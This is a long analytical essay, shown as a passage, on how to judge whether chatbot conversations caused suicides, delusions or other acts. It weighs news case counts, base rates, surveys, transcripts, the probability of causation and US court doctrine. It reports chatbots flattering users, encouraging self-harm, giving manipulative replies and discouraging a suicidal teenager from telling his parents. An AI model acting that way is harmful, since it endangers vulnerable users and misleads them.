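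Among the 61 articles with a classifiable outcome, 35 reported a suicide and 12 a psychiatric hospitalisation. The outcome was fatal in 19 of 21 articles about minors, compared with 17 of 35 about adults aged 18 to 64. The paper's abstract describes the 61 as cases, but there were only 36 cases, so these must be counts of articles. A death covered by ten newspapers would count ten times. The figures therefore measure news coverage and can't establish that suicide is the most common harm or that teenagers are at greater risk than adults.

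Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of the 61 articles, family testimony in 8, and lawsuits or complaints in 7. Only one article relied on a police or medical record. In 38 of the 71 articles, it was unclear whether the person had a history of mental illness, and only 4 mentioned an alternative explanation. Journalists chose their verbs with some care, with 33 articles using "alleged" and only 5 using "caused". But careful wording does little to stop readers from inferring that the chatbot was the cause when they see a disturbing screenshot and no other explanation.

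A case usually reaches the news because somebody found the conversation, connected it to the outcome and told a journalist or a lawyer. News coverage can therefore miss cases as well as favor the most dramatic ones. In RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had asked a chatbot for help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, and most of them had told no one. Their families could not report a connection they didn't know about. Cases in which a chatbot persuades someone to call a friend and nothing further happens don't make the news either.

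Press reports can also be mistaken for clinical evidence. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review in the medical literature, lists Chung and colleagues' whole collection of news articles as "Case 13" in its table of cases. Anyone who adds up the cases in several such reviews may count the same death more than once.

### Deaths that coincide with chatbot use

Some people who use chatbots will die by suicide even if chatbots have no effect on anyone. About 49,000 people died by suicide in the United States in 2023, according to Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*. Suppose that 30% of people use a chatbot in any given week, and that those who die are neither more nor less likely to use one than anybody else. The number of people who would die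 within a week of using a chatbot is then:

49,000 × 0.30 = 14,700 a year

That is about 40 deaths a day from coincidence alone. The 36 cases in the news are a tiny fraction of the yearly total, but this doesn't show that chatbots are safe, because nobody knows what share of such deaths journalists would discover. A complete count of people who died within a week of using a chatbot would be 13,700 a year if chatbots prevented 1,000 of these deaths, and 15,700 if they caused 1,000 more. An investigator who didn't know how many deaths to expect couldn't tell from either count whether chatbots had prevented deaths or caused them.

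Case counts therefore need to be compared with how often similar people who did not die used a chatbot in the same week. Suppose that 40% of people who died had used one in their last week, compared with 30% of the population. The relative risk would be (0.40 ÷ 0.30) ÷ (0.60 ÷ 0.70), or about 1.6. Distress could still explain this if it raises the risk of suicide and leads people to use chatbots. A better comparison group would be people of the same age with a similar history of illness and similar recent troubles.

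Close timing between chatbot use and an outcome often doesn't rule out coincidence. Chung and colleagues could determine the timing in 36 articles, and in 20 of them the gap was under 48 hours. But someone who talks to a chatbot every day will have used it within 48 hours of any outcome, whether or not the chatbot contributed to it.

Conversations about suicide will also precede some deaths by coincidence. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* cites surveys in which 28% of American teenagers used chatbots daily and 20.4% of high-school students had considered attempting suicide. If the two are unrelated, both are true of about 57 pupils in a school of 1,000. Some of them have probably mentioned suicide to the chatbot.

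Coincidental cases become more common as chatbot use grows. The figure in RAND's survey rose from 13.1% to 19.2% in a year. Growth on that scale would produce about 47% more coincidental cases even if chatbots affected nobody, so a rise in reported cases is weak evidence that chatbots have become more dangerous.

### What teenagers report

Surveys can reach people whose experiences never make the news. Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin surveyed a nationally representative sample of 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026), 14.7% reported that a chatbot had encouraged self-harm. The survey's own abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Why Young Teens Are Vulnerable to Conversational AI*, describes these teenagers as "exposed to" self-harm messages. A teenager whose chatbot played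 a character who self-harms might fit the abstract's description even if the chatbot never encouraged self-harm.

It is also unclear whether the 14.7% describes all the teenagers surveyed or only the 60.2% who had ever used a chatbot. *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*, an announcement from Hinduja's university, Florida Atlantic, reports that nearly half of chatbot users had at least one harmful experience, but elsewhere gives the same result for all the teenagers surveyed. The 14.7% represents about 510 teenagers if it refers to everyone surveyed, and about 307 if it refers only to users.

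Careless or joking answers distort a survey's results more when few people can truthfully answer yes. If 5% of respondents falsely claimed to have experienced every harm on the list, they would account for a third of the 14.7%. Boys, heterosexual teenagers and 13-year-olds reported higher rates of most harms, and Hinduja and Patchin found the result for heterosexual teenagers counterintuitive. These groups may really encounter more harmful messages, but higher rates across most harms could also mean that more of their members didn't take the questions seriously.

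About 200 teenagers in this sample would remain even on the smaller base and with 5% of answers discarded. This is reasonable evidence that such messages reach far more people than the cases in the news. The survey does not show what the chatbot wrote, whether the teenager had asked for it, or whether anyone harmed themselves afterwards. A teenager who was already self-harming may have raised the subject, and one who received an alarming message may have closed the app and forgotten about it for months. To estimate any effect, researchers would have to measure self-harm before and after the conversations and compare these teenagers with others equally at risk.

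### When the user's state comes first

The supposed effect may also produce the supposed cause, which is called reverse causation. For example, depression may lead people to rely on a chatbot rather than result from that reliance. Nagata and colleagues cite a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. One study cannot establish the direction for all users, but a survey taken at a single time would have found the same link without showing its direction.

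*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) found a clear example in the transcripts of a 2025 randomised trial. Young adults spent four days reflecting on their careers, either with a chatbot based on GPT-4o or by answering nearly identical questions on a form. The researchers used AI models to label all 17,930 messages from the trial's two studies, and had checked the models' labels against those of human coders. They then compared the conversations with participants' questionnaire answers.

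In the larger study, the chatbot was instructed not to be overly agreeable, yet it praised or reassured participants in 52% of its messages. The share ranged from 24% for one participant to 73% for another. People who received more praise also reported more doubt about their careers, but this doesn't show that flattery undermined their confidence. People who were doubtful before the programme drew more praise from the chatbot, and once the researchers accounted for that initial doubt, the link disappeared.

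Suppose a chatbot praises doubtful people in 60% of its messages to them and confident people in 45%, and that praise changes nobody's mind. The doubtful people will still be more doubtful at the end, and they will have received more praise. An analyst who compares all the participants will therefore find that praise correlates with doubt, but the correlation will disappear if the analyst compares only people who started with the same level of doubt.

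Doubt at the end of the programme was also higher among participants whom the chatbot had asked more often to settle on a goal, a strategy or a next step. After adjusting for initial doubt, age and gender, one standard deviation more of these requests was associated with a quarter of a standard deviation more doubt. Nepal and colleagues consider pressure to decide the best explanation they can draw from their data, but not a proven cause.

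Their caution is justified because the chatbot usually asked again when someone failed to choose. Indecision could have led to both the repeated requests and the later doubt. Adjusting for doubt at the start does not account for doubt that developed during the four days. This was the only one of 32 such tests to give a reliable result, and the smaller study found a weaker link that was not statistically significant. Randomising whether the chatbot repeats its question after a hesitation would distinguish between the two explanations.

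### What a transcript adds

A full transcript with dates and times can rule out some explanations. If a user described a plan on Monday and the chatbot first mentioned it on Tuesday, the chatbot did not give the user the idea. It could still have made the plan seem more reasonable, supplied a missing detail or talked the user out of waiting. The evidence of influence is stronger if the chatbot mentioned the plan first, especially if it suggested something unusual and the user then did exactly that, because such a match is harder to explain as coincidence than the timing alone.

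Researchers can also check whether a user is repeating the chatbot's words. Nepal and colleagues measured how much of the wording in each participant's message also appeared in the chatbot's two preceding messages. The overlap exceeded 20% in only 2 of 6,491 messages, so participants were almost never copying the chatbot. Heavy overlap in another case would suggest that the user had adopted the chatbot's phrasing, although people can also adopt an idea and express it in their own words.

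Chat logs can be particularly informative when a user tries to seek help. If a user writes that they want to tell a parent, the transcript shows whether the chatbot supported this, ignored it or argued against it. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-year-old who died after a chatbot discouraged him from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts. Such a reply is a serious failure whatever its effect, but whether it changed the outcome depends on whether he would otherwise have told them and what they could then have done.

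A transcript may also record a change of plan. In the career programme, people whom the chatbot asked a second time to decide often named a choice, but in weaker words than other participants used. Their commitments averaged 3.82 on a five-point scale of certainty, about half a point lower than the rest. If somebody moves from "I'll wait until spring" to "I'm resigning tomorrow" within three messages, those messages are worth examining closely, though the decision might still have come from an email that arrived in the meantime.

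However, the career trial also shows how a transcript can mislead even careful readers. The randomised comparison found that people who used the chatbot ended the programme slightly less committed to their plans, and slightly more doubtful, than people who filled in the form. Yet in the larger study, participants' average certainty rose from 4.11 in the first message of a session to 4.32 in the last, so anyone reading the sessions would have thought that the chatbot was helping people commit to their plans. The transcripts could not show how settled these participants would have become without the chatbot.

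A transcript also doesn't show the user's state of mind. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* points out that two people can write similar things in very different mental states, and that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least. Transcripts leave out arguments at home, sleepless nights, conversations in other apps and whatever the person did after logging off. Readers can disagree even about what a transcript does include. When two trained coders labelled 100 of the career chatbot's messages, they agreed only modestly beyond chance on which ones challenged the participant, partly because challenges were so rare.

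Screenshots are weaker evidence than a full log because somebody chose which messages to show. A reader who sees only 20 alarming messages from a log of 3,000 cannot tell whether the rest are similar or include repeated advice to see a doctor.

An investigator also cannot recover a lost conversation by asking the chatbot the same questions again. Cantor and colleagues repeatedly put 30 suicide-related questions to five AI models, through both their public websites and the programming interfaces (APIs) that software developers use. The models answered the riskiest questions directly 4.6% of the time on the websites and 24.8% of the time through the APIs. A reconstruction therefore shows only what a model might have written, and only if the investigator uses the same version and means of access as in the original conversation.

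### How doctors judge a single case

Doctors have a similar problem when a patient falls ill after taking a medicine. Many use the Naranjo scale, ten questions that a Canadian team published in 1981. Each answer adds or subtracts points, and an unknown answer scores zero. A total of 9 or more rates the drug as a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 as "probable", 1 to 4 as "possible", and zero or less as "doubtful". The table applies the same questions to a suicide that followed chatbot use.

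| Question about the drug | Points | In a death after chatbot use |
|---|---|---|
| Do conclusive earlier reports of this reaction exist? | Yes +1 | None that rule out other causes |
| Did the reaction come after the drug? | Yes +2, no −1 | A dated log can show this |
| Did the patient improve after stopping it? | Yes +1 | Impossible to test |
| Did the reaction return when the patient took it again? | Yes +2, no −1 | Impossible to test |
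| Could something else have caused the reaction? | Yes −1, no +2 | Usually yes |
| Did the reaction return with a placebo? | Yes −1, no +1 | Impossible to test |
| Did the blood contain a toxic amount? | Yes +1 | No known toxic amount of conversation |
| Did the severity change with the dose? | Yes +1 | Perhaps, but distress can also increase use |
| Did the patient react similarly on an earlier occasion? | Yes +1 | Perhaps, if an earlier crisis followed chatbot use |
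| Does objective evidence confirm the reaction? | Yes +1 | Yes |

For a person with a history of depression who dies after using a chatbot, the score would typically be 2 − 1 + 1 = 2, which makes the chatbot a "possible" cause. Most of the 14,700 coincidental deaths would also be classed as "possible", because the people who died had used a chatbot beforehand and most of them probably had other troubles. The highest score a death could realistically reach is 7, which would make the chatbot a "probable" cause but not a "definite" one. For a score of 7, an investigator would have to rule out every other cause and find both that the person had an earlier crisis after using a chatbot and that they got worse with heavier use.

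The scale is useful for showing which evidence is missing, although it was not designed for conversations and its points are not probabilities. Doctors learn a great deal by stopping a drug and, when it is safe, restarting it, but neither is possible after a death. The question about other causes can shift the total by three points, as much as the question about the order of events, but the press hardly ever addresses it.

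Delusions allow a better test, because the person survives and can stop using the chatbot. If the delusions fade when the person stops and return when they resume, coincidence is less likely. But the test rarely isolates the chatbot's effect. A hospital may take away the phone on the same day that it provides medication and a full night's sleep. Going back to the chatbot may also be an early sign of relapse rather than its cause.

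In cases of delusion, the kind of effect an investigator is looking for also matters. Nagata and colleagues describe a classification in which AI may act as a catalyst for new symptoms, an amplifier of existing ones, a co-author of the delusion or merely its object. Without the chatbot, the person might have stayed well in the first case, had milder symptoms in the second, believed a different story in the third, or been just as ill with a delusion about something else in the fourth. A transcript full of talk about a conscious machine could come from any of the four.

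### Analyses of many conversations

AI companies can examine far more conversations than any clinic could. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. It looked for "disempowerment", which includes cases where a chatbot distorts a user's picture of reality or leads the user to act against their own values. It used automated tools to find conversations that could lead to disempowerment, and the smaller number in which disempowerment appeared to have happened.

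Severe cases were rare. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The study estimates that about one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, which would be some 76,000 a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. Software development accounted for around 40% of use and carried minimal risk. Signs of vulnerability tended to occur with the potential for disempowerment, but reverse causation can produce such a link, since a user in crisis may draw different replies from the chatbot.

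The study did not check what users later did, so it could detect an action only if the user reported it in a chat, for example by writing that they had sent the angry message Claude drafted for them. The rate of realised disempowerment could therefore undercount people who acted, since some may send the message and never mention it. It could also overcount people who acted because of the chatbot, since some may report sending a message they would have written anyway.

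Other analyses of real conversations also do not measure how the conversations affected people. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* drew on keystrokes recorded as young people typed, so it did not depend on their memories. It found violent and sexual role-play, but the young people relatively rarely sought support for emotional or behavioural problems. This may be consistent with surveys in which many teenagers say they have asked a chatbot for such help, because someone who asks once is counted in a survey but adds only a few lines to a log. The study did not measure what happened to the young people after risky conversations. According to Nagata and colleagues, an analysis of 35,000 conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, identified manipulative and abusive replies, but identifying such replies does not show how they affected users.

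The career study is much smaller, but it followed people up with questionnaires on the same evening, at the end of the programme and a month later. Across 48 tests, no feature of a day's conversation reliably predicted how participants felt that evening, and nothing predicted their answers after a month. The questionnaires measured attitudes, and the researchers did not check whether anyone changed jobs. For young people at risk of suicide, Zuromski and colleagues found no research that had followed chatbot users over time to measure their later risk or whether they sought help.

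*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* proposes that clinicians report suspected episodes, that patients donate their transcripts, and that researchers link these to hospital admissions, changes in medication and self-harm. The linked records would show much of what happened after the user logged off. But a collection that starts from suspected episodes would still include only people who came to harm. Researchers would also need transcripts from people who were equally distressed and talked to the same chatbot but recovered, and clinicians have no reason to report those people.

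## From a group's risk to one person's case

Even a good comparison group shows only whether a chatbot raises the risk of an act, not whether it caused one particular person's act.

*The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) illustrates the difference with Ann, who has a headache. In a large trial on people like her, 30% recovered after taking aspirin and 12% recovered without it. If Ann is deciding whether to take aspirin, those two rates are all she needs. If she has already taken it and recovered, the aspirin may not be the cause, because she may be one of the people who would have recovered anyway.

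Courts also face the gap between a group's risk and one person's case. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) describes a lawsuit in which more than 3,000 women claimed that the drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The court was willing to consider that the highest dose could cause diabetes, but found that nobody could establish that the drug had caused the disease in the two women whose cases received closer attention.

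### Limits on the probability of necessity

In terms of each person's two outcomes, the probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that Y(0) was 0 for someone who was exposed and acted:

PN = P(Y(0) = 0 | exposed, Y(1) = 1)

No experiment can measure this directly, but Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show how closely the rates in an experiment confine it. If p1 is the rate of the act with the exposure, p0 is the rate without it, and the exposure is random, then:

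max(0, (p1 − p0)/p1) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − p0)/p1)

Of the hundred people in the petition example, 45 would sign after a chat and 25 would sign without one. At most 25 of the 45 signers would have signed anyway, so the chat must have caused at least 20 of the 45 signatures, which gives the lower limit of 44%. The upper limit is 100% because the 25 who would sign without a chat could all be among the 55 who don't sign after one, in which case the chat caused all 45 signatures.

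The true value in the example is 25 out of 45, or 56%, but a researcher who saw only the two rates could tell just that it lies between 44% and 100%. For Ann, the limits are 60% and 100%. The upper limit falls below 100% only when the two rates add up to more than 100%, because some people must then act in both cases.

A bigger experiment would measure the rates more precisely but would not bring the limits closer together. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) points out that even the best possible data on groups would leave uncertainty about the individual.

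The limits shrink to a single number if the exposure never prevents the act in anyone. PN then equals the lower limit, (p1 − p0)/p1, or 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk. Epidemiologists call this the excess fraction. Data can refute the assumption, if the exposed group acts less often than the unexposed group, but can't confirm it. The assumption is false in the petition example, where the chat dissuades five people from signing, so the excess fraction is about 11 percentage points too low.

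### Does the risk have to double?

Many lawyers and expert witnesses use the rule of thumb that an exposure probably caused a person's illness only if it at least doubles the risk. A relative risk of 2 gives an excess fraction of 50%, and civil courts commonly ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. According to Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a federal court in California reasoned in 1982 that a relative risk above 2 was enough to attribute a nerve disease to the swine flu vaccine.

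That reasoning is sound if the exposure was as good as random and the person resembles the people in the study, because PN must then exceed 50%. But a relative risk below 2 doesn't make the exposure an unlikely cause. In the petition example, the relative risk is only 1.8 (45 ÷ 25), yet the chat caused 56% of the signatures. Tian and Pearl therefore call the rule of requiring a relative risk above 2 a conservative reading of "more probable than not".

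The rule also ignores timing. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, imagine former soldiers exposed to radiation in a nuclear test. 24 of them develop leukaemia within 20 years, when 18 would have done so without the radiation. The excess fraction is 6 ÷ 24, or 25%. The radiation may have caused six cases and had no effect on the other 18. Or it may have harmed all 24 soldiers by bringing every case forward by five years, including six that would otherwise have appeared after the 20 years. Both explanations give the same totals, so a larger study would not distinguish them.

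A chatbot could lead a few people to resign who would otherwise never have resigned, or it could lead everyone who resigns to do so some months sooner. The number of resignations by the end of the year could be the same in both cases. In *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, Greenland (1999) describes treating the excess fraction as the probability of causation, without qualification, as one of the most common errors experts make. He notes that this error has entered precedents and legislation.

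Schachtman Law, a legal blog, defends the rule. It accepts that Greenland's objections could be true in a given case, but argues that anyone who relies on them should have to produce evidence. If some people are especially susceptible, researchers can study that subgroup and apply the doubling argument within it. The blog also lists scientists who have endorsed the idea since 1980.

This is a reasonable argument about the burden of proof. If statistics are the only evidence and they place PN between 44% and 100%, the claimant has not shown that it exceeds 50%, but the defendant has not shown that it is below 50% either. Studying subgroups doesn't solve the timing problem, which recurs in each one. The rule is defensible as a limit on what anyone can prove from two rates alone, but it is a poor guide to whether a chatbot made the difference, particularly when there is a transcript to read.

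### What a 13% increase means for one death

The 13% rise in suicides after a celebrity's suicide is a relative risk of 1.13, which gives an excess fraction of 0.13 ÷ 1.13, or 11.5%. Out of every 113 suicides in the following weeks, 13 are above the expected number.

This does not mean that each death had an 11.5% chance of being caused by the coverage. The 13 excess deaths are a net figure. If the coverage led to 23 deaths and prevented 10, the total would still be 113, but the share caused by the coverage would be 20%. The excess also leaves out deaths that the coverage brought forward within the same few weeks. Because suicide is rare, the formula's upper limit is 100%, so the rates alone can't rule out a much larger share.

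The probability that the coverage caused a particular person's death can also be lower than 11.5%, because that figure averages over everyone who died, including people the coverage never reached, for whom the probability is zero. Suppose half the population saw the coverage and both halves had the same risk beforehand. All 13 extra deaths would then be among those who saw it. That group would have 63 deaths instead of the expected 50, so its excess fraction would be 21%.

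Suicides by the reported method rose by 30%, which gives a different excess fraction, 23%. But some of those people might have died by another method if they had never seen the report. So the 23% applies only to whether the report led to a death by that method, while a family usually wants to know whether it led to a death by any method.

### Facts about the person

An investigator usually knows more about someone than whether they were exposed. Suppose that researchers had asked the hundred people, before any chat, whether they planned to sign, and got these results:

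| Before the chat | People | Sign with a chat | Sign without a chat | Limits on PN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned to sign | 30 | 24 | 22 | 8% to 33% |
| Did not plan to sign | 70 | 21 | 3 | 86% to 100% |
| Everyone | 100 | 45 | 25 | 44% to 100% |

The chat probably wasn't the cause if a signer had already planned to sign, but it almost certainly was if they hadn't. Asking about plans also lowers the upper limit on the probability that the chat was the cause for a signer whose plans nobody recorded. That limit drops from 100% to 64%, because the chat can have caused at most 29 of the 45 signatures (8 of the 24 by people who had planned to sign and all 21 of the others).

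A fact of this kind can also widen the range of possible values for PN. In an example from Dawid and colleagues, a treatment doubles the overall recovery rate, so PN is at least 50%. For patients with a certain trait, PN is at least 80%. For those without it, the treatment halves the recovery rate, and PN could be anything from zero to 100%.

Whether someone chose to open a chatbot is also a fact about that person. In the earlier example, 50 of the hundred choose to open the chat and 40 of them sign, as do 5 of the other 50. An experiment would show that 25 of the hundred sign if nobody chats. Five of these are the signers who didn't open the chat, so the other 20 must be chatters. Since 40 chatters signed, at least 20 of them would not have signed without the chat. Only 10 chatters didn't sign, so at least 10 of the 20 who would have signed anyway are among the 40 signers. The chat therefore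 made the difference for between 20 and 30 of the 40, which puts PN between 50% and 75%, a much narrower range than the experiment alone gives.

Tian and Pearl use the same method on an invented drug. In an experiment, 16 patients per 1,000 die with the drug and 14 without it, an excess fraction of only 12.5%. Among patients who choose for themselves, 2 of the 1,000 who take the drug and 28 of the 1,000 who avoid it die. At the experiment's rate of 14 per 1,000, 28 deaths would be expected among all 2,000 patients if none took the drug. The patients who avoided it already account for all 28, so the two who took it and died would have survived without it, and PN is 100%. But if the experiment had found just one more death per 1,000 without the drug, 15 instead of 14, the lower limit on PN would fall from 100% to zero.

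A change of plan in the middle of a conversation can be even more informative. Dawid and colleagues work through an example in which an exposure acts entirely through one intermediate step. If their numbers applied to a chat, 25% of people would change their plan during a persuasive chat and 2.5% during a neutral one. Of those who changed it, 90% would sign, compared with 10% of everyone else. Overall, 30% would sign after the persuasive chat and 12% after the neutral one, so the limits would be 60% and 100%, as they were for Ann.

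If the transcript shows that a signer changed plan, the lower limit rises to 80%, because at least nine in ten of the changes depended on the persuasive chat and at least eight in nine of the signatures that followed depended on the change (9/10 × 8/9 = 80%). If the signer's plan never changed, the upper limit falls to about 3%.

These figures assume that the chat affects signing only by changing the plan, and that nothing else influences both. A chatbot that gives someone the resolve to carry out an existing plan would violate the first assumption, and the transcript might show no change in the plan. An unchanged plan is therefore weaker evidence against causation than the 3% figure implies, especially for acts that people often consider for a long time before attempting.

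Even knowing a person's exact chances might not settle the matter. The undecided person has a 70% chance of signing after a chat and a 30% chance without one. If the same luck would have applied in both cases, and the chat could only push the person towards signing, PN is (70 − 30) ÷ 70, or 57%. If luck would have played out independently without the chat, PN is 70%, the chance of not signing without it. Dawid and Musio regard the choice of what to hold fixed between the real world and the imagined one as "a matter of imagination rather than science".

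### More than one cause

A decision can have several causes, and the probabilities that each was a cause need not add up to 100%. Greenland and Robins give the example of lung cancers that develop only because a person both smoked and worked with asbestos. Removing either exposure would have prevented the cancer, so each is fully a cause. Similarly, someone might resign only because they had slept badly for a month and a chatbot then encouraged them. Proving that exhaustion caused the resignation would not rule out the chatbot as another cause. Dawid and colleagues recommend asking whether something was *a* cause rather than *the* cause.

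The counterfactual test fails when each of two influences would have been enough without the other. Greenland and Robins describe a soldier at the Somme who dies from machine-gun fire ten seconds before a shell explodes in his trench. He might have died that day even if the gun had missed, but the bullet still killed him. Similarly, a chatbot might persuade someone at noon to sign a petition that a friend would have persuaded them to sign that evening. The person would have signed by midnight without the chatbot, even though it was the chatbot that persuaded them.

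Asking why the person signed at noon, and not just why they signed, resolves that case. It doesn't help if the chatbot and the friend make their appeals at the same moment and either appeal would have been enough. The person would still have signed if only one of them had been absent, so by the simple test neither caused the signature. Removing both would have prevented it, which shows that they caused it jointly but not how much each contributed.

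In the petition example, such people are among the 20 who sign either way. The 56% covers only signatures that depended on the chat, so it leaves out people whom the chat persuaded but something else would have persuaded anyway. This matters more as the number of chatbots grows. If a user would have received the same encouragement from a rival product, each company could truthfully claim that removing its own chatbot would have changed nothing.

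Statisticians have not agreed on a replacement for the simple test. Dawid and Musio analyze only cases with a single suspected cause, and think a detailed statistical treatment of competing causes should wait until the principles are clearer.

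## How courts decide whether words caused an act

When a family sues over a death, a judge or jury has to decide whether the defendant caused it, even if statisticians disagree. The family must show that the defendant owed the dead person a duty of care and breached it. It must then prove factual cause, meaning that the breach made a difference to what happened, and proximate cause, meaning that the death was closely enough connected to the breach for the defendant to be responsible. The chatbot lawsuits discussed here are all in American courts, so American rules matter most.

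### Factual cause

Courts usually ask whether the defendant's conduct was a but-for cause of the harm, which means that the harm would not have happened without it. This is the counterfactual from the petition example, except that the court imagines away only the wrongful part of the conduct. If a driver doing 50 miles an hour in a 30 zone kills a pedestrian, the court asks what would have happened at 30, not if the driver had stayed at home. If the pedestrian stepped out so late that a car doing 30 would also have killed them, the speeding was not a but-for cause of the death, even though the driving was.

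The but-for test fails when either of two causes would have been enough, as when a chatbot and a friend persuade someone with the same plea at the same moment. American courts faced this problem in cases about fires. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire from a railway engine may have merged with another before it burned the plaintiff's property. The Minnesota Supreme Court allowed the jury to hold the railway liable if its fire was a "material or substantial element" in the damage.

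California, where dozens of suits against OpenAI are pending, now uses a substantial-factor test in most negligence cases. Its standard jury instruction describes a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. The factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. Judges usually add that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. This addition in effect requires but-for causation, except where each of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. The test is therefore stricter than the term "substantial factor" suggests, although a juror who remembers only the word "contributed" may apply it loosely.

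Families can argue that a suicide nearly always has several causes, and that a company responsible for one of them can be liable despite the others. They can also rely on an old rule that defendants must take their victims as they find them, so a victim's unusual fragility is no excuse. Companies can reply that someone already close to suicide might have died at about the same time without the chatbot. The rule about fragile victims does not remove the families' need to prove otherwise.

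### Proximate cause and foreseeability

A but-for cause can be too remote to create liability. The shop that sold a teenager's phone is a but-for cause of every conversation on it, but no court would hold the shop responsible for them. The proximate cause requirement limits liability to the kinds of harm that made the conduct risky. Courts also consider whether some later event was so independent or unexpected that responsibility should pass to whoever caused it. These decisions are judgements about responsibility that an experiment cannot settle.

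A defendant's liability depends heavily on how precisely it had to foresee the harm. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University was planning. This defence is strong if the law requires knowledge of one user's plan, but much weaker if the company only had to foresee that some users would become violent.

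In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to pause a wrongful-death suit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide while a related state case went ahead. He reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks a company knew about, and that these may differ for self-harm and harm to others, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*. Evidence that chatbots worsen suicidal thoughts would not necessarily show that OpenAI should have foreseen a killing.

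The date of the evidence also matters. A study published before a death can help show both that a chatbot was capable of causing it and that the company should have foreseen it. A study published afterwards can help show only the first point.

### The standard of proof

In a civil case, the family must show that each element of its claim is more likely than not true. The doubling-of-risk rule of thumb comes from this threshold. In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove each element beyond reasonable doubt.

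Under the civil standard of proof, a small difference in probability can change the verdict. A juror who thinks there is a 51% chance that the chatbot made the difference should find that it caused the act, but not if they put the chance at 49%. Many states then reduce the damages if the victim or somebody else was also to blame. These percentages of blame are separate from the probability of causation, so a jury can be certain that a company's conduct was a but-for cause and still assign the company only 30% of the fault.

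Defendants usually ask the judge to dismiss the case long before trial. At that stage, the judge assumes the family's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they make a plausible legal claim. A ruling that the case may continue is therefore not evidence that the chatbot caused the act.

### When the person chose to act

For a long time, most American courts treated suicide as breaking the chain of causation. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a passenger injured in a train collision died by suicide eight months later. His family argued that the injuries had disturbed his mind. The US Supreme Court held that the railway was not liable, because his death was not a result that anyone would naturally expect from a collision. The ruling was about proximate cause, so the railway could win even if the passenger would have lived had the trains not collided.

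Courts made exceptions where the choice seemed less free. One applies when the defendant's wrongdoing made a person so mentally ill that they could not resist the impulse to kill themselves. California added another in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). If a defendant meant to cause serious mental distress, and that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide, the family can sue without showing that the impulse was irresistible.

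A further exception covers hospitals, prisons and others who have a person in their care. In the British case of *Reeves v. Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999), a prisoner whom the police knew to be a suicide risk killed himself in his cell. The House of Lords decided that his choice did not break the chain of causation, because the purpose of the police's duty was to prevent that choice. But it halved the damages because he was partly responsible.

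A person's medical history can help either side. If someone was already ill before using a chatbot, it is harder to show that the chatbot caused the illness or that the person would have acted differently without it. But if the person told the chatbot about the illness, the danger was easier to foresee.

Families suing over harm to teenagers have a good argument that the old rule does not fit. The rule depends on a free and informed choice, and a child in crisis who has spent months confiding in a product that encourages more use is hardly making one. Companies can answer that they do not have custody of their users and cannot watch or restrain them as a hospital can. They can add that if foreseeability alone were enough, anyone who spoke carelessly to a depressed friend might be liable for the friend's death.

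### A record and a phone call

Two cases from before the chatbot lawsuits show how much the way words reach a person can affect a court's decision. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the parents of a 19-year-old who died by suicide after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records sued the singer and his record company. Their son had emotional problems and abused alcohol. They claimed that the music had encouraged him to die and that the defendants knew it would appeal to troubled young people.

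The California Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal of the case without having to decide whether the young man would have lived if he had not heard the music. It held that the First Amendment protected the songs because they were neither intended nor likely to cause immediate suicides. It also found that the death was not a reasonably foreseeable result of releasing the records.

The parents in *McCollum* had compared their case to *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), in which a radio station ran a contest that sent teenagers racing across Los Angeles to find a disc jockey. Two of them forced another driver off the road and killed him, and the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station. The *McCollum* court distinguished a station that urged its listeners on in real time from a musician whose recordings came out years earlier and who had no live exchange with any particular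 listener.

On this point a chatbot is closer to the radio station than to the record, because it responds to one person, often within seconds, and can react to signs of danger. The comparison is imperfect because the station's staff planned the contest and knew what they were broadcasting, while no employee of a chatbot company chooses each reply. Still, a company that relies on *McCollum* has to explain why the decision should apply to a chatbot when the record involved no live exchange.

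Michelle Carter was 17 when her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, died by suicide in Massachusetts in 2014. For some time before his death, she had sent him text messages encouraging him to kill himself. A judge sitting without a jury convicted her of involuntary manslaughter, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction in *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019).

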